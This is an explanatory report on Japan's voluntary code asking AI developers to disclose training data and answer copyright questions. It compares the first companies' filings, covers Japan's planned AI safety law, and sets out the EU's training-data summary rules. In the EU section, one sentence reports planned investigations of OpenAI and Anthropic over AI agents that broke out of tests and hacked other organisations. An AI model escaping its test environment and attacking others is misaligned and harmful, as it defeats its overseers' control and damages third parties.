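A week later, Amber V described mixed reactions among Japanese internet users. Many were glad that the government was acting on infringement, but some doubted that companies, especially large foreign ones, would follow rules without penalties. Her article gives no survey figures, so it can't show how common either view was. In October, Google and ABEJA declined to answer questions about individual web addresses, which gave some support to those doubts.

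## What happens to a company that does not follow the code?

A company that does not follow the code faces no official consequences. The government can't fine it or order it to disclose anything, and the secretariat doesn't judge whether a company's reasons for declining a principle are good enough. The company may still lose customers, and the government has not ruled out legislation. But the AI bill the government was preparing in November 2026 is about cyberattacks and similar dangers, not training data.

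### How a company gets on the list

A company that accepts the code publishes a statement of acceptance on its website. It also describes how it implements each principle or explains why it doesn't. It then sends the secretariat a short form with the page's address, and the secretariat adds the company to the public list.

A company can accept all three principles, follow only the first, explain why it declines the other two, and still appear on the list beside a company that answers every request. Google and ABEJA, which decline questions about individual URLs, both filed on the first day, 春夏冬 reports. The list doesn't show such differences because the secretariat publishes only each company's name and the web address of its disclosures. It leaves out the contact details given on the form, so an illustrator has to find a contact on the company's own site.

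The secretariat does not review disclosures and, according to the Cabinet Office's filing form, will not answer questions from third parties about them. If the illustrator thinks Asagiri has given an absurd reason for refusing her request, she can tell Asagiri or the public, but she can't get a ruling from the secretariat.

The drafters generally expect a yearly update, but they provide no procedure for removing a company that stops updating its page or publishes something false. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation, one commenter wanted a way to deal with false declarations, such as checking the history of corrections.

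| What the company does | What the drafters expect next | What the secretariat does |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all three principles | A yearly update | Lists it |
| Declines a principle for a good reason | A yearly update | Lists it |
| Declines a principle for a poor reason | A better explanation | Lists it |
| Accepts a principle but in effect doesn't carry it out | A further explanation | Has no procedure for removing it |
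| Never files | Nothing specific | Encourages its industry to file |

Publishing nothing can even be legally safer. If Asagiri publishes that its crawlers obey robots.txt and this turns out to be untrue, customers could complain that it misled them, and an opponent in a lawsuit could quote the statement.

### What counts as an explanation?

The code's general test is broad: according to the Cabinet Office's English translation, a company may decline a principle it considers inappropriate in its particular circumstances if it thoroughly explains why. It should also make sufficient efforts to gain the understanding of both rights holders and users, but it doesn't have to persuade them, which would often be impossible. In January, the Japan Association of New Economy complained that the standard for explanations was unclear. It asked for collections of good examples, covering both companies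 that follow the principles and companies that explain why they don't.

The final text has more specific rules for a few common excuses. Under Principles 2 and 3, a company that says it has no system for answering requests should also state when it expects to have one, taking its size into account. 渡邉 lists this rule among the five main points he wants corporate legal departments to know. Suppose Asagiri has twelve employees and writes that it will open a desk for requests on 1 April 2027. That would be an explanation, but "we are not currently able to accept requests" would not. The code sets no latest date, though, so Asagiri could announce a new one every year.

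A company can also explain that an answer is technically impossible, if it gives the necessary grounds. Asagiri might write that KasumiBot saved pictures without their web addresses until June 2025, and that it has no other record connecting the two. An outsider couldn't verify this, but could ask, for example, why the company changed its practice in June and whether its supplier kept the addresses.

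At the expert panel's August meeting, Yosuke Okada of ABEJA asked whether a company could cite a trade secret as grounds for claiming technical impossibility. An official said no, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Okada replied that this interpretation was open to debate, but that the company would have given an explanation either way.

The distinction matters more to the illustrator who asked, because she would waste her money seeking a court order for a record of the addresses that Asagiri doesn't have. If Asagiri has the record but considers it secret, a court order might still work.

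The drafters also anticipated companies that accept a principle and then use their terms of service to avoid it. Suppose Asagiri accepts Principle 2, but its terms limit answers to public datasets, though nearly all its pictures came from its own crawler. Asagiri would still have to explain why it set that limit.

### Can a company say that it costs too much?

On 18 August, Shin, the panel member who works with AI in the games industry, said on behalf of start-ups that doing what the drafters wanted would be fairly heavy work. Shin asked how far a small company could give lack of money as a reason for not doing it.

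The official replied that the clause covered only technical impossibility and that it would be quite hard to accept cost alone as an explanation. Companies already have to meet social norms besides those on intellectual property, and the official expected them to earn enough to pay for compliance. The official acknowledged, however, that if the necessary technology were so expensive that only a few companies could use it, access might be practically impossible for the rest. Each company would have to judge its own case.

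This answer is reasonable for a large company but harsher on a small one. The rules soften it by letting a start-up start taking requests late, charge a modest fee and answer only a few requests a month. A company can therefore use cost to justify a limited service, but not a flat refusal.

The official's answer has less force in practice than it seems to, and is mainly useful to critics, who can quote it. The secretariat doesn't accept or reject explanations, so it would still list a start-up that wrote only "we can't afford this".

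Shin also asked whether the government hoped an ecosystem would develop around the rules as they matured, and the official agreed this was part of the idea. If other firms began selling cheap tools for recording where training data came from, a lack of money would become a less convincing excuse.

### How well has the method worked in finance?

Much of this procedure comes from Japan's Stewardship Code, under which an investment firm also publishes its acceptance, reviews it yearly and sends the web address to a government office that keeps a list. By the end of May 2014, three months after the Financial Services Agency's expert council finished that code, 127 institutional investors had accepted it, and the number passed 300 within a decade.

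A voluntary list can therefore attract a large part of an industry. But fund managers had a strong reason to join, because the pension funds that hire them wanted them to. The Government Pension Investment Fund, one of the world's largest investors, itself accepted the code in 2014 and expected its managers to do the same. The number of signatories is also weak evidence of how well they look after their clients' money.

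The sister code for listed companies gives a better idea of how companies use explanations. At the end of 2015, about 12% of the companies that had reported to the Tokyo Stock Exchange complied with all 73 of the code's principles. The other 88% explained at least one departure, so explaining was normal and not the sign of a bad company. This is encouraging for AI companies with a real reason to decline a principle.

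Studies of comply-or-explain codes have found that companies often explain their departures poorly. In *Corporate governance in the UK: Is the comply or explain approach working?* (2010), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud examined 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the British code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. In a 2011 green paper, the European Commission cited a study of several countries that found more than 60% of explanations insufficient. Some companies said only that they had departed from a recommendation.

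Both studies are old and European, but in 2025 the Financial Services Agency (金融庁) relayed a similar criticism of merely formal responses in Japan. The preface to the Japanese code for listed companies had already warned against superficial explanations in boilerplate language. The AI secretariat has made boilerplate easier by publishing sample answers that any company can copy.

A false claim to follow the AI code is also less likely to come to light than a false claim about a board, because an investor can count the independent directors on a board but nobody outside Asagiri can see which pirate sites its crawler skipped. If the experience in finance is a guide, many companies will join the list, many of their explanations will be thin, and it will be difficult to tell which claims of full compliance are true.

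### Why investors had more power

Shareholders can punish a company without help from a regulator or a court if they dislike its explanation. In March 2023, Canon proposed an all-male board, although the governance code calls for diversity on boards. Its chairman and chief executive, Mitarai Fujio, kept his seat with only 50.59% of the vote. Canon put a woman on the board the following year.

The stock exchange also backs the code for listed companies. Under the listing rules, a company that departs from a principle must explain why, and the exchange can act against it if it doesn't. The AI code lacks this backing, so an AI company can refuse both to follow the principles and to explain why.

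The drafters hope that "market principles" will reward AI companies with good practices. But most of the people the code is meant to protect are not these companies' customers. An illustrator whose drawing Asagiri copied may never have bought anything from Asagiri, so she cannot take her business elsewhere. The app's individual users are customers, but most of them probably care more about the quality of the pictures than about how Asagiri answers letters from illustrators.

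Large rights holders have more influence if they own something that a developer wants. A publisher with a well-organised archive could refuse to license it to a developer that doesn't answer requests under Principle 2, or could write a duty to answer them into the licence. That duty could cover requests from individual authors as well as from the publisher. This only works if the developer needs the archive enough to pay for it, and Article 30-4 often lets developers copy the same works from the open web for free.

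An AI company's shareholders could also ask questions, particularly if they fear lawsuits. But their interests only partly match those of creators, because a shareholder who fears lawsuits may well prefer the company to give potential claimants as little information as possible.

Somebody also has to read and compare the disclosures. In finance, advisory firms are paid to do this. Nobody has an obvious commercial reason to do it for illustrators, so the work would probably fall to journalists, researchers or associations such as CODA. They could start by publishing a table of which listed companies answer requests, what they charge and how long they take.

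### Customers' checks on suppliers

Business customers are the closest substitute for investors. One commenter in the government's consultation hoped that companies would use disclosures under the code as a standard for checking AI suppliers before choosing one.

Suppose the drinks company has settled with the illustrator over the fox and now wants a safer design tool. Its legal department can check whether Hakomi's maker and Asagiri are on the list and read what they published about filters and requests. It can also ask whether Asagiri would answer a question under Principle 3 before a new carton goes to print. If it doesn't like the answer, the company can buy a competitor's product.

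The drinks company can also put its requirements into the contract. If Hakomi's maker promises to follow Principle 3 and then refuses to answer, it has breached the contract. Private contracts could therefore make parts of a voluntary code binding. But the promise would protect only the drinks company, and the illustrator normally couldn't enforce it.

A customer's interests also differ from the illustrator's. The customer mainly wants to avoid paying damages, and several large AI companies already promise to cover some copyright claims against their business customers. A customer with such a promise has less reason to ask what is in the training data, and may be content with a supplier that has a good filter and a large legal budget but tells rights holders nothing.

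### Public contracts and stock exchange listings

The government is itself a large customer. In May 2025, its Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI, with a procurement checklist. That version appeared fifteen months before the code, but the agency could add a question about whether the supplier has accepted the code. This would take the government almost no effort and would give suppliers a definite reason to file.

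The secretariat has been cautious about such links and dropped its earlier passage on rewards. But in August, Yosuke Okada was still worried about public tenders and stock exchanges' reviews of companies that want to list. His company, ABEJA, went through such a review before it listed in 2023. The minutes record no reply from the secretariat on this point.

Okada's concern about listings is plausible, though the drafters don't mention them. An exchange examines whether an applicant manages its legal risks properly, and for an AI company these include copyright claims. An examiner could reasonably ask whether the applicant follows the code and, if not, why. A good explanation ought to be enough, since the code allows it. But a cautious examiner or procurement officer might treat a start-up's explanation as a failure. The company would then have to comply to win the contract or the listing,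 and would lose the flexibility the drafters intended.

Ministries have good reason to ask bidders about the code without requiring them to follow every principle. A ministry could ask each bidder for a link to its disclosures and read the explanations. This would be fairer to small companies than accepting only full compliance, and it would mean the explanations are read by someone who can respond to a bad one.

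Companies could also face pressure from the courts, because a claimant might use the code as evidence of what a careful AI company does. For example, if a developer took no steps to stop its system from producing infringing pictures, a claimant could cite the code's measure on filters to argue that the developer was negligent, though the judge would be free to disagree.

### Could disclosure become compulsory?

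The code's revision clause leaves room for legislation, but it contains no date for a review and no measure of failure.

At the August meeting, Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the panel, asked the secretariat to check frequently how the code was working and to update it promptly. The official agreed and added that the government might have to consider legislation.

One commenter in the consultation wanted the government to start considering legislation if a certain number of companies did not follow the code, but the drafters adopted no such threshold. A simple count would be a poor guide. If fifty small companies filed but the providers of the three most popular chatbots did not, the list would be long, yet most people in Japan would be using services outside it. Better measures would be the share of users the listed companies serve and how many requests they answer.

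The code does not ask companies to report how many requests they received or refused, and the secretariat has not arranged to collect those figures. The government could therefore reach its first review with a list of names and little evidence about Principles 2 and 3. Rights holders who want a law could help their case by keeping dated copies of their requests and the answers, and by publishing the totals through their associations. AI companies that think the code works could publish the same figures.

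The intellectual property plan of June 2026 includes work on civil remedies and collective enforcement, which may help creators sooner. Collective enforcement could matter a great deal to illustrators, because a hundred of them might share the cost of a lawsuit that none could afford alone. But they would still need evidence that a developer had used their drawings, which stronger remedies don't provide. The plan also covers fuller disclosure of the intellectual property that companies own, according to Sekiguchi, but that would not show which works their crawlers have copied.

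### The revision of the AI Promotion Act

The government is now preparing penalties for AI companies, but these concern safety rather than compliance with the code. A Cabinet Office working group on the AI Promotion Act first met on 28 October 2026, two days after the secretariat began accepting filings under the code. At its second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed safety duties for companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of capability, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The present Act only allows the government to investigate and give guidance and advice.

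A week later, the group had an outline of the changes. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) lists five subjects for the law:

- a duty to take measures against risks from AI
- reports to the government, both after serious harm and when officials ask for information
- government powers to issue recommendations and orders
- penalties for companies that breach the reporting duty or disobey an order
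- a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models.

None of the five is about training data or copyright. The group limited the new rules to AI that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. It rejected a single law for all AI risks and wanted existing laws and guidelines to keep covering other areas. Copyright is presumably one of these areas, so the outline leaves the Principles Code unchanged.

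On 27 November, a government panel outlined a draft of the bill, which the government wants to finalise early and submit to parliament. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, a requirement apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill would not give an illustrator the right to ask either company about her drawing. If officials demanded records after a serious incident, the company would send them to the government rather than to her.

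The outline is still relevant to the code as evidence about voluntary cooperation. The working group noted that some companies had not cooperated with the government's investigations under Article 16 of the present Act, but it did not name the companies or the investigations. If some companies do not cooperate with the government, an individual artist can hardly expect every company to answer her.

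The proposed penalties could also serve as a model for a later law on training data. A company would face a penalty if it ignored a demand for a report or did not follow government instructions, but not merely for developing an AI system or failing to take a safety measure. The group calls these "indirect" penalties. A similar law on training data could leave Article 30-4 unchanged and penalise only a refusal to answer a proper question. Nobody in the government has proposed this, and it would raise the same arguments about trade secrets and cost as Principle 2.

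AI companies also gave evidence to the working group. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that companies would have to meet before releasing a system. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer among the first to file under the code, said that Japanese companies would carry an unfair share of the burden if the law didn't reach foreign services. The outline would cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent.

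Anthropic's statement was about safety and doesn't commit the company to compulsory disclosure of training data. But SB Intuitions' argument applies equally to the code, and a law with penalties is one way to deal with foreign companies that ignore the code. The government has decided that the risk of cyberattacks justifies such a law, but it has not yet decided that copyright does.

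## What have companies filed so far?

Five companies filed on 26 October 2026, the first day the secretariat accepted filings: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions. Google and ABEJA decline to answer individual questions under Principles 2 and 3, while SB Intuitions agrees to answer them within limits it sets. The secretariat's list of filers, updated on 27 October, did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta or NTT.

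### The first five

SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms company SoftBank, develops Japanese language models. ABEJA builds AI systems for other businesses and knew the code unusually well before it filed. Its lawyer, Furukawa, spoke for eleven start-ups at the April hearing, and Yosuke Okada of ABEJA sat on the expert panel. Truth-Science and By My Side Labs are much less well known. 春夏冬 does not describe their answers, but compares those of the other three companies.

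ABEJA's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also came out eleven months earlier, under the voluntary G7 scheme that Furukawa later recommended to the panel as the truly international one. Such a report describes how a company identifies and manages risks, but the company does not have to answer inquiries from outsiders about their web pages. ABEJA has now set the same limit under the Japanese code.

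The other ten start-ups did not file that day. They include Stockmark, Laboro.AI and Ridge-i, according to the joint paper that the Cabinet Office published. Some may be exempt. One of the ten, ugo, makes robots, and the secretariat wrote an exemption partly with robot makers in mind. Others may still have been preparing their disclosures, although the government had adopted the code two months earlier.

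### What the three companies disclose

The table compares the three companies' answers, as 春夏冬 reports them.

| | Google | ABEJA | SB Intuitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 1: most useful details | List of crawlers; a setting for refusing AI training | Part of its training data is public | Covers the Sarashina3 models, among others; has a request form |
| Principle 2: questions from rights holders | Declines | Declines | Answers as far as it considers reasonable |
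| Principle 3: questions from users | Declines | Declines | Answers as far as it considers reasonable |
| Reason for declining | The model doesn't store URLs; no reliable way to answer; risk to secrets and security | It doesn't hold the URLs that were crawled | None needed |
| What a person can do instead | Refuse the use of her pages for training | Search the public data | Send the form |

Google's disclosure, a PDF dated 26 October, covers the matters under Principle 1 for the foundation models and services that Google offers to the public in Japan. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which a company can build many products.) This broad scope prevents Google from leaving out an awkward product. But the code also calls for each model's name, version, history and training process. An illustrator with a question about an image generator needs the entry for that generator,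 since a general description of Google's models would be of little use to her.

The crawler list is the most specific part of Google's outline that 春夏冬 describes. The drafters ask for both the crawlers' names and the period over which each one collected data, so a list of names is only part of what they want.

Google-Extended is a name that site owners can put in robots.txt to refuse the use of their pages for AI training. It has no crawler of its own. Google visits the page with its ordinary crawlers and then checks whether the owner has refused, so the name Google-Extended never appears in a server log. An illustrator who finds Googlebot in her log knows that Google copied her page, but can't tell from the log whether Google used the copy for search, training or both. Google introduced the setting in September 2023, so site owners couldn't use it to refuse training before then.

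ABEJA's most useful disclosure is where to find the training data it has published. The samples in the Cabinet Office's *Summary of disclosure items Specific examples* only name the public datasets a company used. With access to the data itself, a novelist can search for sentences from her book, and may find them even if they came from someone else's website. An answer under Principle 2 would not normally tell her about such copies. But ABEJA has published only some of its data, so her book could be in the rest even if her search finds nothing.

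SB Intuitions accepts requests through a form on its website and has published a policy that covers what it will answer and how long that may take. This is more helpful than the secretariat's sample, which includes a copyright contact point but no timetable.

These details are better than the samples, but they cover only a few of the 17 matters and, like the samples, include no quantities.

The Cabinet Office's translation of the Principles Code says disclosures are expected to become more standardised over time. The first three don't look much alike. Google published a dated document, while ABEJA and SB Intuitions used pages on their own websites. A dated document makes it easier to see what the company disclosed at the time. Companies can edit a web page later, and although the code calls for them to announce updates, a saved copy is useful for anyone who may need the original wording.

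### Google's three reasons

Google declined Principles 2 and 3 because it says disclosure URL by URL does not reflect "current technical reality" (現在の技術的現実). The drafters' guidance on explanations accepts this type of reason, and lists being "inconsistent with technological realities" as an example. Google still had to show that its claim was true, and its three arguments do this with varying success.

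Google's first argument was that a foundation model is not a database and stores neither the original data nor their URLs. The trade associations had made the same argument in April. It is weak in both cases because a request concerns the company's own files, not the model.

Google's second argument is that it currently has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a particular URL for training. This is more relevant than its first argument and could reflect a serious problem. Google has many models and versions, and a hasty search might miss a dataset. A company has good reason to avoid giving a false "no" that a lawyer could then rely on in court.

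But "we have no mechanism" can mean two things. If Google discarded the addresses, it can't recover them for existing models and could invoke the clause on technical impossibility. If it kept the addresses but never built a tool to search them, it lacks a system for answering requests, and the drafters expect it to state when that system will be ready. 春夏冬 notes that Google gave a technical explanation for the lack of a mechanism and no date. An outsider can't tell from that explanation which situation Google is in, so it is hard to accept as complete.

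The third argument is that publishing such information could reveal trade secrets or information about safety and security. The drafters exempted both, but they still expect companies to consider requests sincerely, even when an answer may involve a trade secret. Google refused all requests in advance. Limiting requests would have been a milder form of protection.

The third argument is also hard to reconcile with the second. If Google can't find out whether it used a page, it has no secret about that page to reveal. Google's lawyers could reply that they are arguing in the alternative, meaning that Google can't answer now and would still have reasons not to if it could. That is a normal way to argue, but it suggests that a new search tool alone would not change Google's answer.

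Google could improve its explanation without revealing any web addresses. It could state whether it keeps addresses with its training data, from what date, and for which kinds of data. It could also explain why it can't say whether its crawler covered a given domain, which is the narrower question in the drafters' typical example. Google has given a much fuller explanation than "we are not currently able to accept requests", but it has not shown that an answer is impossible.

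### ABEJA's missing addresses

ABEJA said it declined both principles because it does not hold the URLs crawled for its training datasets. It asks people to search the public part of its data themselves if they need to.

ABEJA's reason is shorter than Google's and more relevant, because it concerns the company's records rather than the inside of the model. The questions under Principle 2 cover only information that a company can easily access and check. If ABEJA has no addresses, it has nothing to check the questions against, and it could fairly say that the principle requires nothing more of it.

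The drafters want "necessary grounds" for a claim of technical impossibility, but a bare statement that the records don't exist gives none. An illustrator reading it can't tell whether ABEJA's crawler never logged the addresses, ABEJA deleted them, or a supplier left them out, in which case the supplier might still have a copy. Furukawa had given the panel a fuller explanation in April, but it is in the minutes of a government hearing, which the illustrator would have no reason to look for.

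His evidence also raises a doubt about how much ABEJA's refusal covers. If the company has the list of starting pages that he said developers typically have, it could answer questions about some domains, even though it can't answer questions about individual pages. If it has no such list, saying so would make its explanation considerably stronger.

Another gap concerns models built on another company's model. In 2025 ABEJA released a Japanese model based on Qwen, which was developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. ABEJA can't be expected to hold the web addresses that Alibaba's training data came from. Anyone with a question about that data would have to ask Alibaba, which was not on the October list, so knowing who developed Qwen doesn't get them an answer.

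ABEJA's reason may also weaken with time, because the company now knows what people will ask and could keep the addresses for any new dataset. A yearly update would be a natural place to state whether it has started doing so.

### How SB Intuitions will answer

SB Intuitions accepted the code for its Sarashina3 series and other models. A rights holder can ask whether a URL is in the training or validation data or among its sources. A user can ask the same about the URL of content identical or similar to something they generated. The company will answer "within the range it judges reasonable", taking into account how it has stored and managed its records.

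Including sources lets the company confirm a website even when it can't find the individual page, but it also makes a "yes" ambiguous. Suppose a novelist has put the first three chapters of a book on her website, and SB Intuitions tells her that the address is "in the data or their sources". This could mean that the model was trained on her chapters, or only that the crawler once visited her site, so she should ask which it was.

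SB Intuitions, which built its own web crawler, probably has some records to search. *独自日本語Webコーパス構築のための巡回クロール基盤構築* (石原, 2026), a set of slides on the crawler, gives two reasons for building it. Only about 5% of Common Crawl is in Japanese. Common Crawl also limits how many pages it takes from each domain, so it may miss much of a large and useful Japanese site that a company's own crawler could cover more deeply.

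It also has more control over its records, because its crawler must have the address of every page it fetches, and the company can keep those addresses.

"Within the range it judges reasonable" gives SB Intuitions plenty of freedom. It might answer fully about pages from its own crawler and decline to search anything older, or it might decide that most requests are unreasonable. The drafters invite companies to take cost and technical difficulty into account in their policies, so the phrase does not breach the code. But they also want a further explanation from a company whose own rules leave almost nothing of a principle it has accepted. Nobody can tell yet whether SB Intuitions will need to give one, because that depends on how it answers real requests.

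SB Intuitions should also tell people which records it no longer has. Otherwise the novelist could mistake "we found nothing in the data we kept" for "we did not use your book".

She is still in a better position than someone who asks Google or ABEJA. The illustrator with the fox may not gain much, because her complaint is about a picture and SB Intuitions is known mainly for language models. The filing matters more to novelists, journalists and others who write in Japanese.

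In the first filings, the Japanese company SB Intuitions accepted the individual questions, while Google, an American company, and ABEJA, a Japanese one, refused them equally firmly. These filings only partly support the expectation of some panel members that Japanese companies would comply dutifully and foreign ones would make excuses. A company's records and its view of the legal risk may matter as much as its nationality, though three companies are far too few to show a pattern.

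### Who is missing?

A small company may have been missing from the list because it is exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic were also missing, but none of the exemptions fits ChatGPT or Claude, which are general-purpose services that anyone in Japan can use. CODA, the anti-piracy association, has been in dispute with OpenAI over Japanese characters. Perplexity, which three newspaper groups are suing, was not on the list either, nor were Midjourney, Adobe and Stability AI, whose image generators are the kind that worry illustrators most.

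These companies haven't necessarily rejected the code. The secretariat warns that a filing can take time to appear, and the list of 27 October covered a single day. Later news reports don't seem to have named any new filers, but the secretariat could have added a company without anyone writing about it.

On 23 October, three days before filings opened, the digital minister, Furukawa, said at a press conference that the government would follow up as it saw what companies filed, and would need to update the code from time to time. The Digital Agency is also revising its guideline on how ministries use generative AI, and has yet to decide whether to include the contents of other guidelines, including this code. If it does, OpenAI and Microsoft would have a commercial reason to file, which they now lack.

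Some of the missing companies are cooperating on robots.txt, one of the subjects of Principle 1. ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026) reported on 1 November that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would support a common signal for AI training. Site owners will be able to state their wishes to all of them with one entry, instead of looking up the name of each company's crawler. An Anthropic employee said in a personal capacity that the company would support the signal too.

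This signal may be more useful to an illustrator with her own website than another outline on the secretariat's list, and she doesn't need a lawyer to use it. It can't help with the fox drawing if a company has already copied it.

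## How does the code compare with the rules in the EU and California?

EU and Californian law require developers to publish a summary of their training data, while Japan's code only asks them to. The EU's rules are the most detailed of the three and the only ones with large fines. They have led companies that were missing from Japan's list in October, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to publish summaries, but many of these are vague. Japan's code goes further in asking companies to answer questions about particular web addresses, though this difference is smaller than it looks.

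### The European opt-out

The EU's AI Act places two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can do many different tasks. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs. Under Article 53(1)(d), it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

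The opt-out comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material). A copyright owner can withdraw this permission by reserving their rights, and a developer then needs a licence. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable, so a line in robots.txt that has little legal effect in Japan can determine whether copying is lawful in the EU. Research institutes have a separate exception, which owners can't opt out of.

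*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) argues that the opt-out works only if the criteria for a valid reservation are clear, which in practice means standardised, machine-readable signals. Meta paid for the research, but artists need clear criteria as much as developers do, since an artist who writes "no AI training" under each drawing can't be sure that this is a valid reservation.

According to the AI Act's preamble, every provider that puts a model on the EU market should have such a copyright policy, wherever it trained the model. This could help artists in Japan, because a developer that sells in Europe needs a system for respecting opt-outs and may well use it everywhere. Lawyers disagree about whether a preamble can extend European copyright rules to copying done outside the EU.

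A provider can show that it meets the duty by signing the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories promise to:

- write a copyright policy and keep it up to date
- leave paywalls alone and exclude known pirate sites when they crawl the web
- obey robots.txt and other widely used opt-out signals
- take reasonable steps to prevent infringing output
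- name a contact for copyright owners and deal with their complaints.

Most of these also appear among the protective measures in Japan's Principle 1. The EU's code is voluntary too, but a company that doesn't sign it must meet Article 53(1)(c) in some other way. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security. A Japanese company that ignores the Principles Code has no equivalent legal duty.

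### What the EU template asks for

Providers write the public summary on a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which also gives instructions. For each kind of data, the provider ticks one of three size ranges. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so models trained on 11 trillion and 60 trillion tokens fall in the same range. Open Future, which had proposed its own design for the form, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced precise quantities with broad ranges.

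The rest of the form asks for more or less detail depending on where the data came from:

| Source | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one and a link to it. "Large" means more than 3% of the public data of that kind. |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what kinds of data |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
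| Its own crawling | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the types of site, and a list of the largest domains |
| Users | Whether it trained on their data, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

The list of domains is the most valuable entry for rights holders. The provider ranks all the domains it scraped by how much content it took from each, and lists the top 10%. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped 2 million domains would have to name 200,000 of them, while a small company with the same data would name 1,000.

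The rule also has a large gap because it covers only domains that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl, a public dataset, would name the dataset and list no domains. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule soon after the template came out.

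In some ways the EU form covers less than Japan's outline. It excludes documents that a system retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them, though a provider may describe them voluntarily. A European newspaper with a complaint like the one against Perplexity would therefore get little help from the summary. The form also has no entry for watermarks or for filters against infringing output.

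The EU rules require more detail than Japan's code about models built on other models. Under both, a provider that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added, but in the EU it must also name the original model and link to that model's summary, if there is one. In Japan, the secretariat's example shows a company declining to name the original model.

However, many companies that adapt models don't have to fill in the EU form. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that fine-tunes an image model on forty drawings by one artist would use far less. If it offered the result to the public in Japan, the Principles Code would apply to it, so Japan's rules apply more widely to this kind of imitation.

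### Deadlines and fines

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they no longer have some of the information, or finding it would be a disproportionate burden, they can leave it out and justify the gap. This exception, which covers only those older models, is the closest the EU comes to "comply or explain".

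The Commission acts through its AI Office. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

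Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a complaint tool. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU had asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the training data form, to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine for not answering.

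The Commission has a more urgent concern than training data, though. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that broke out of tests and hacked other organisations.

The AI Office also does not check whether a provider used a particular work, such as an artist's drawings, though it can check whether the provider filled in the form correctly.

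### What developers have published in Europe

For the first few months, the largest developers published almost nothing using the Commission's form. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Both companies described their training data only briefly, in the general documents released with the models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

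Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft that wasn't labelled as a summary. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The team graded the five documents against 242 small questions, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. Each answer scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and important questions counted for more. They used the scores to give one grade for transparency (how clear and complete the information was) and another for usefulness (whether a reader could act on it).

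Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

The grades measure how well a company filled in the form, so a high grade doesn't always mean that the company revealed much. Bria AI, which trains its image model only on licensed pictures, scored 95% for usefulness partly because the template asks for little about licensed data. An artist still couldn't learn from the completed form whose pictures Bria licensed. The researchers also treated optional entries as compulsory, so a poor grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

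Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission could impose fines. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 summaries. The Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't specify which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers.

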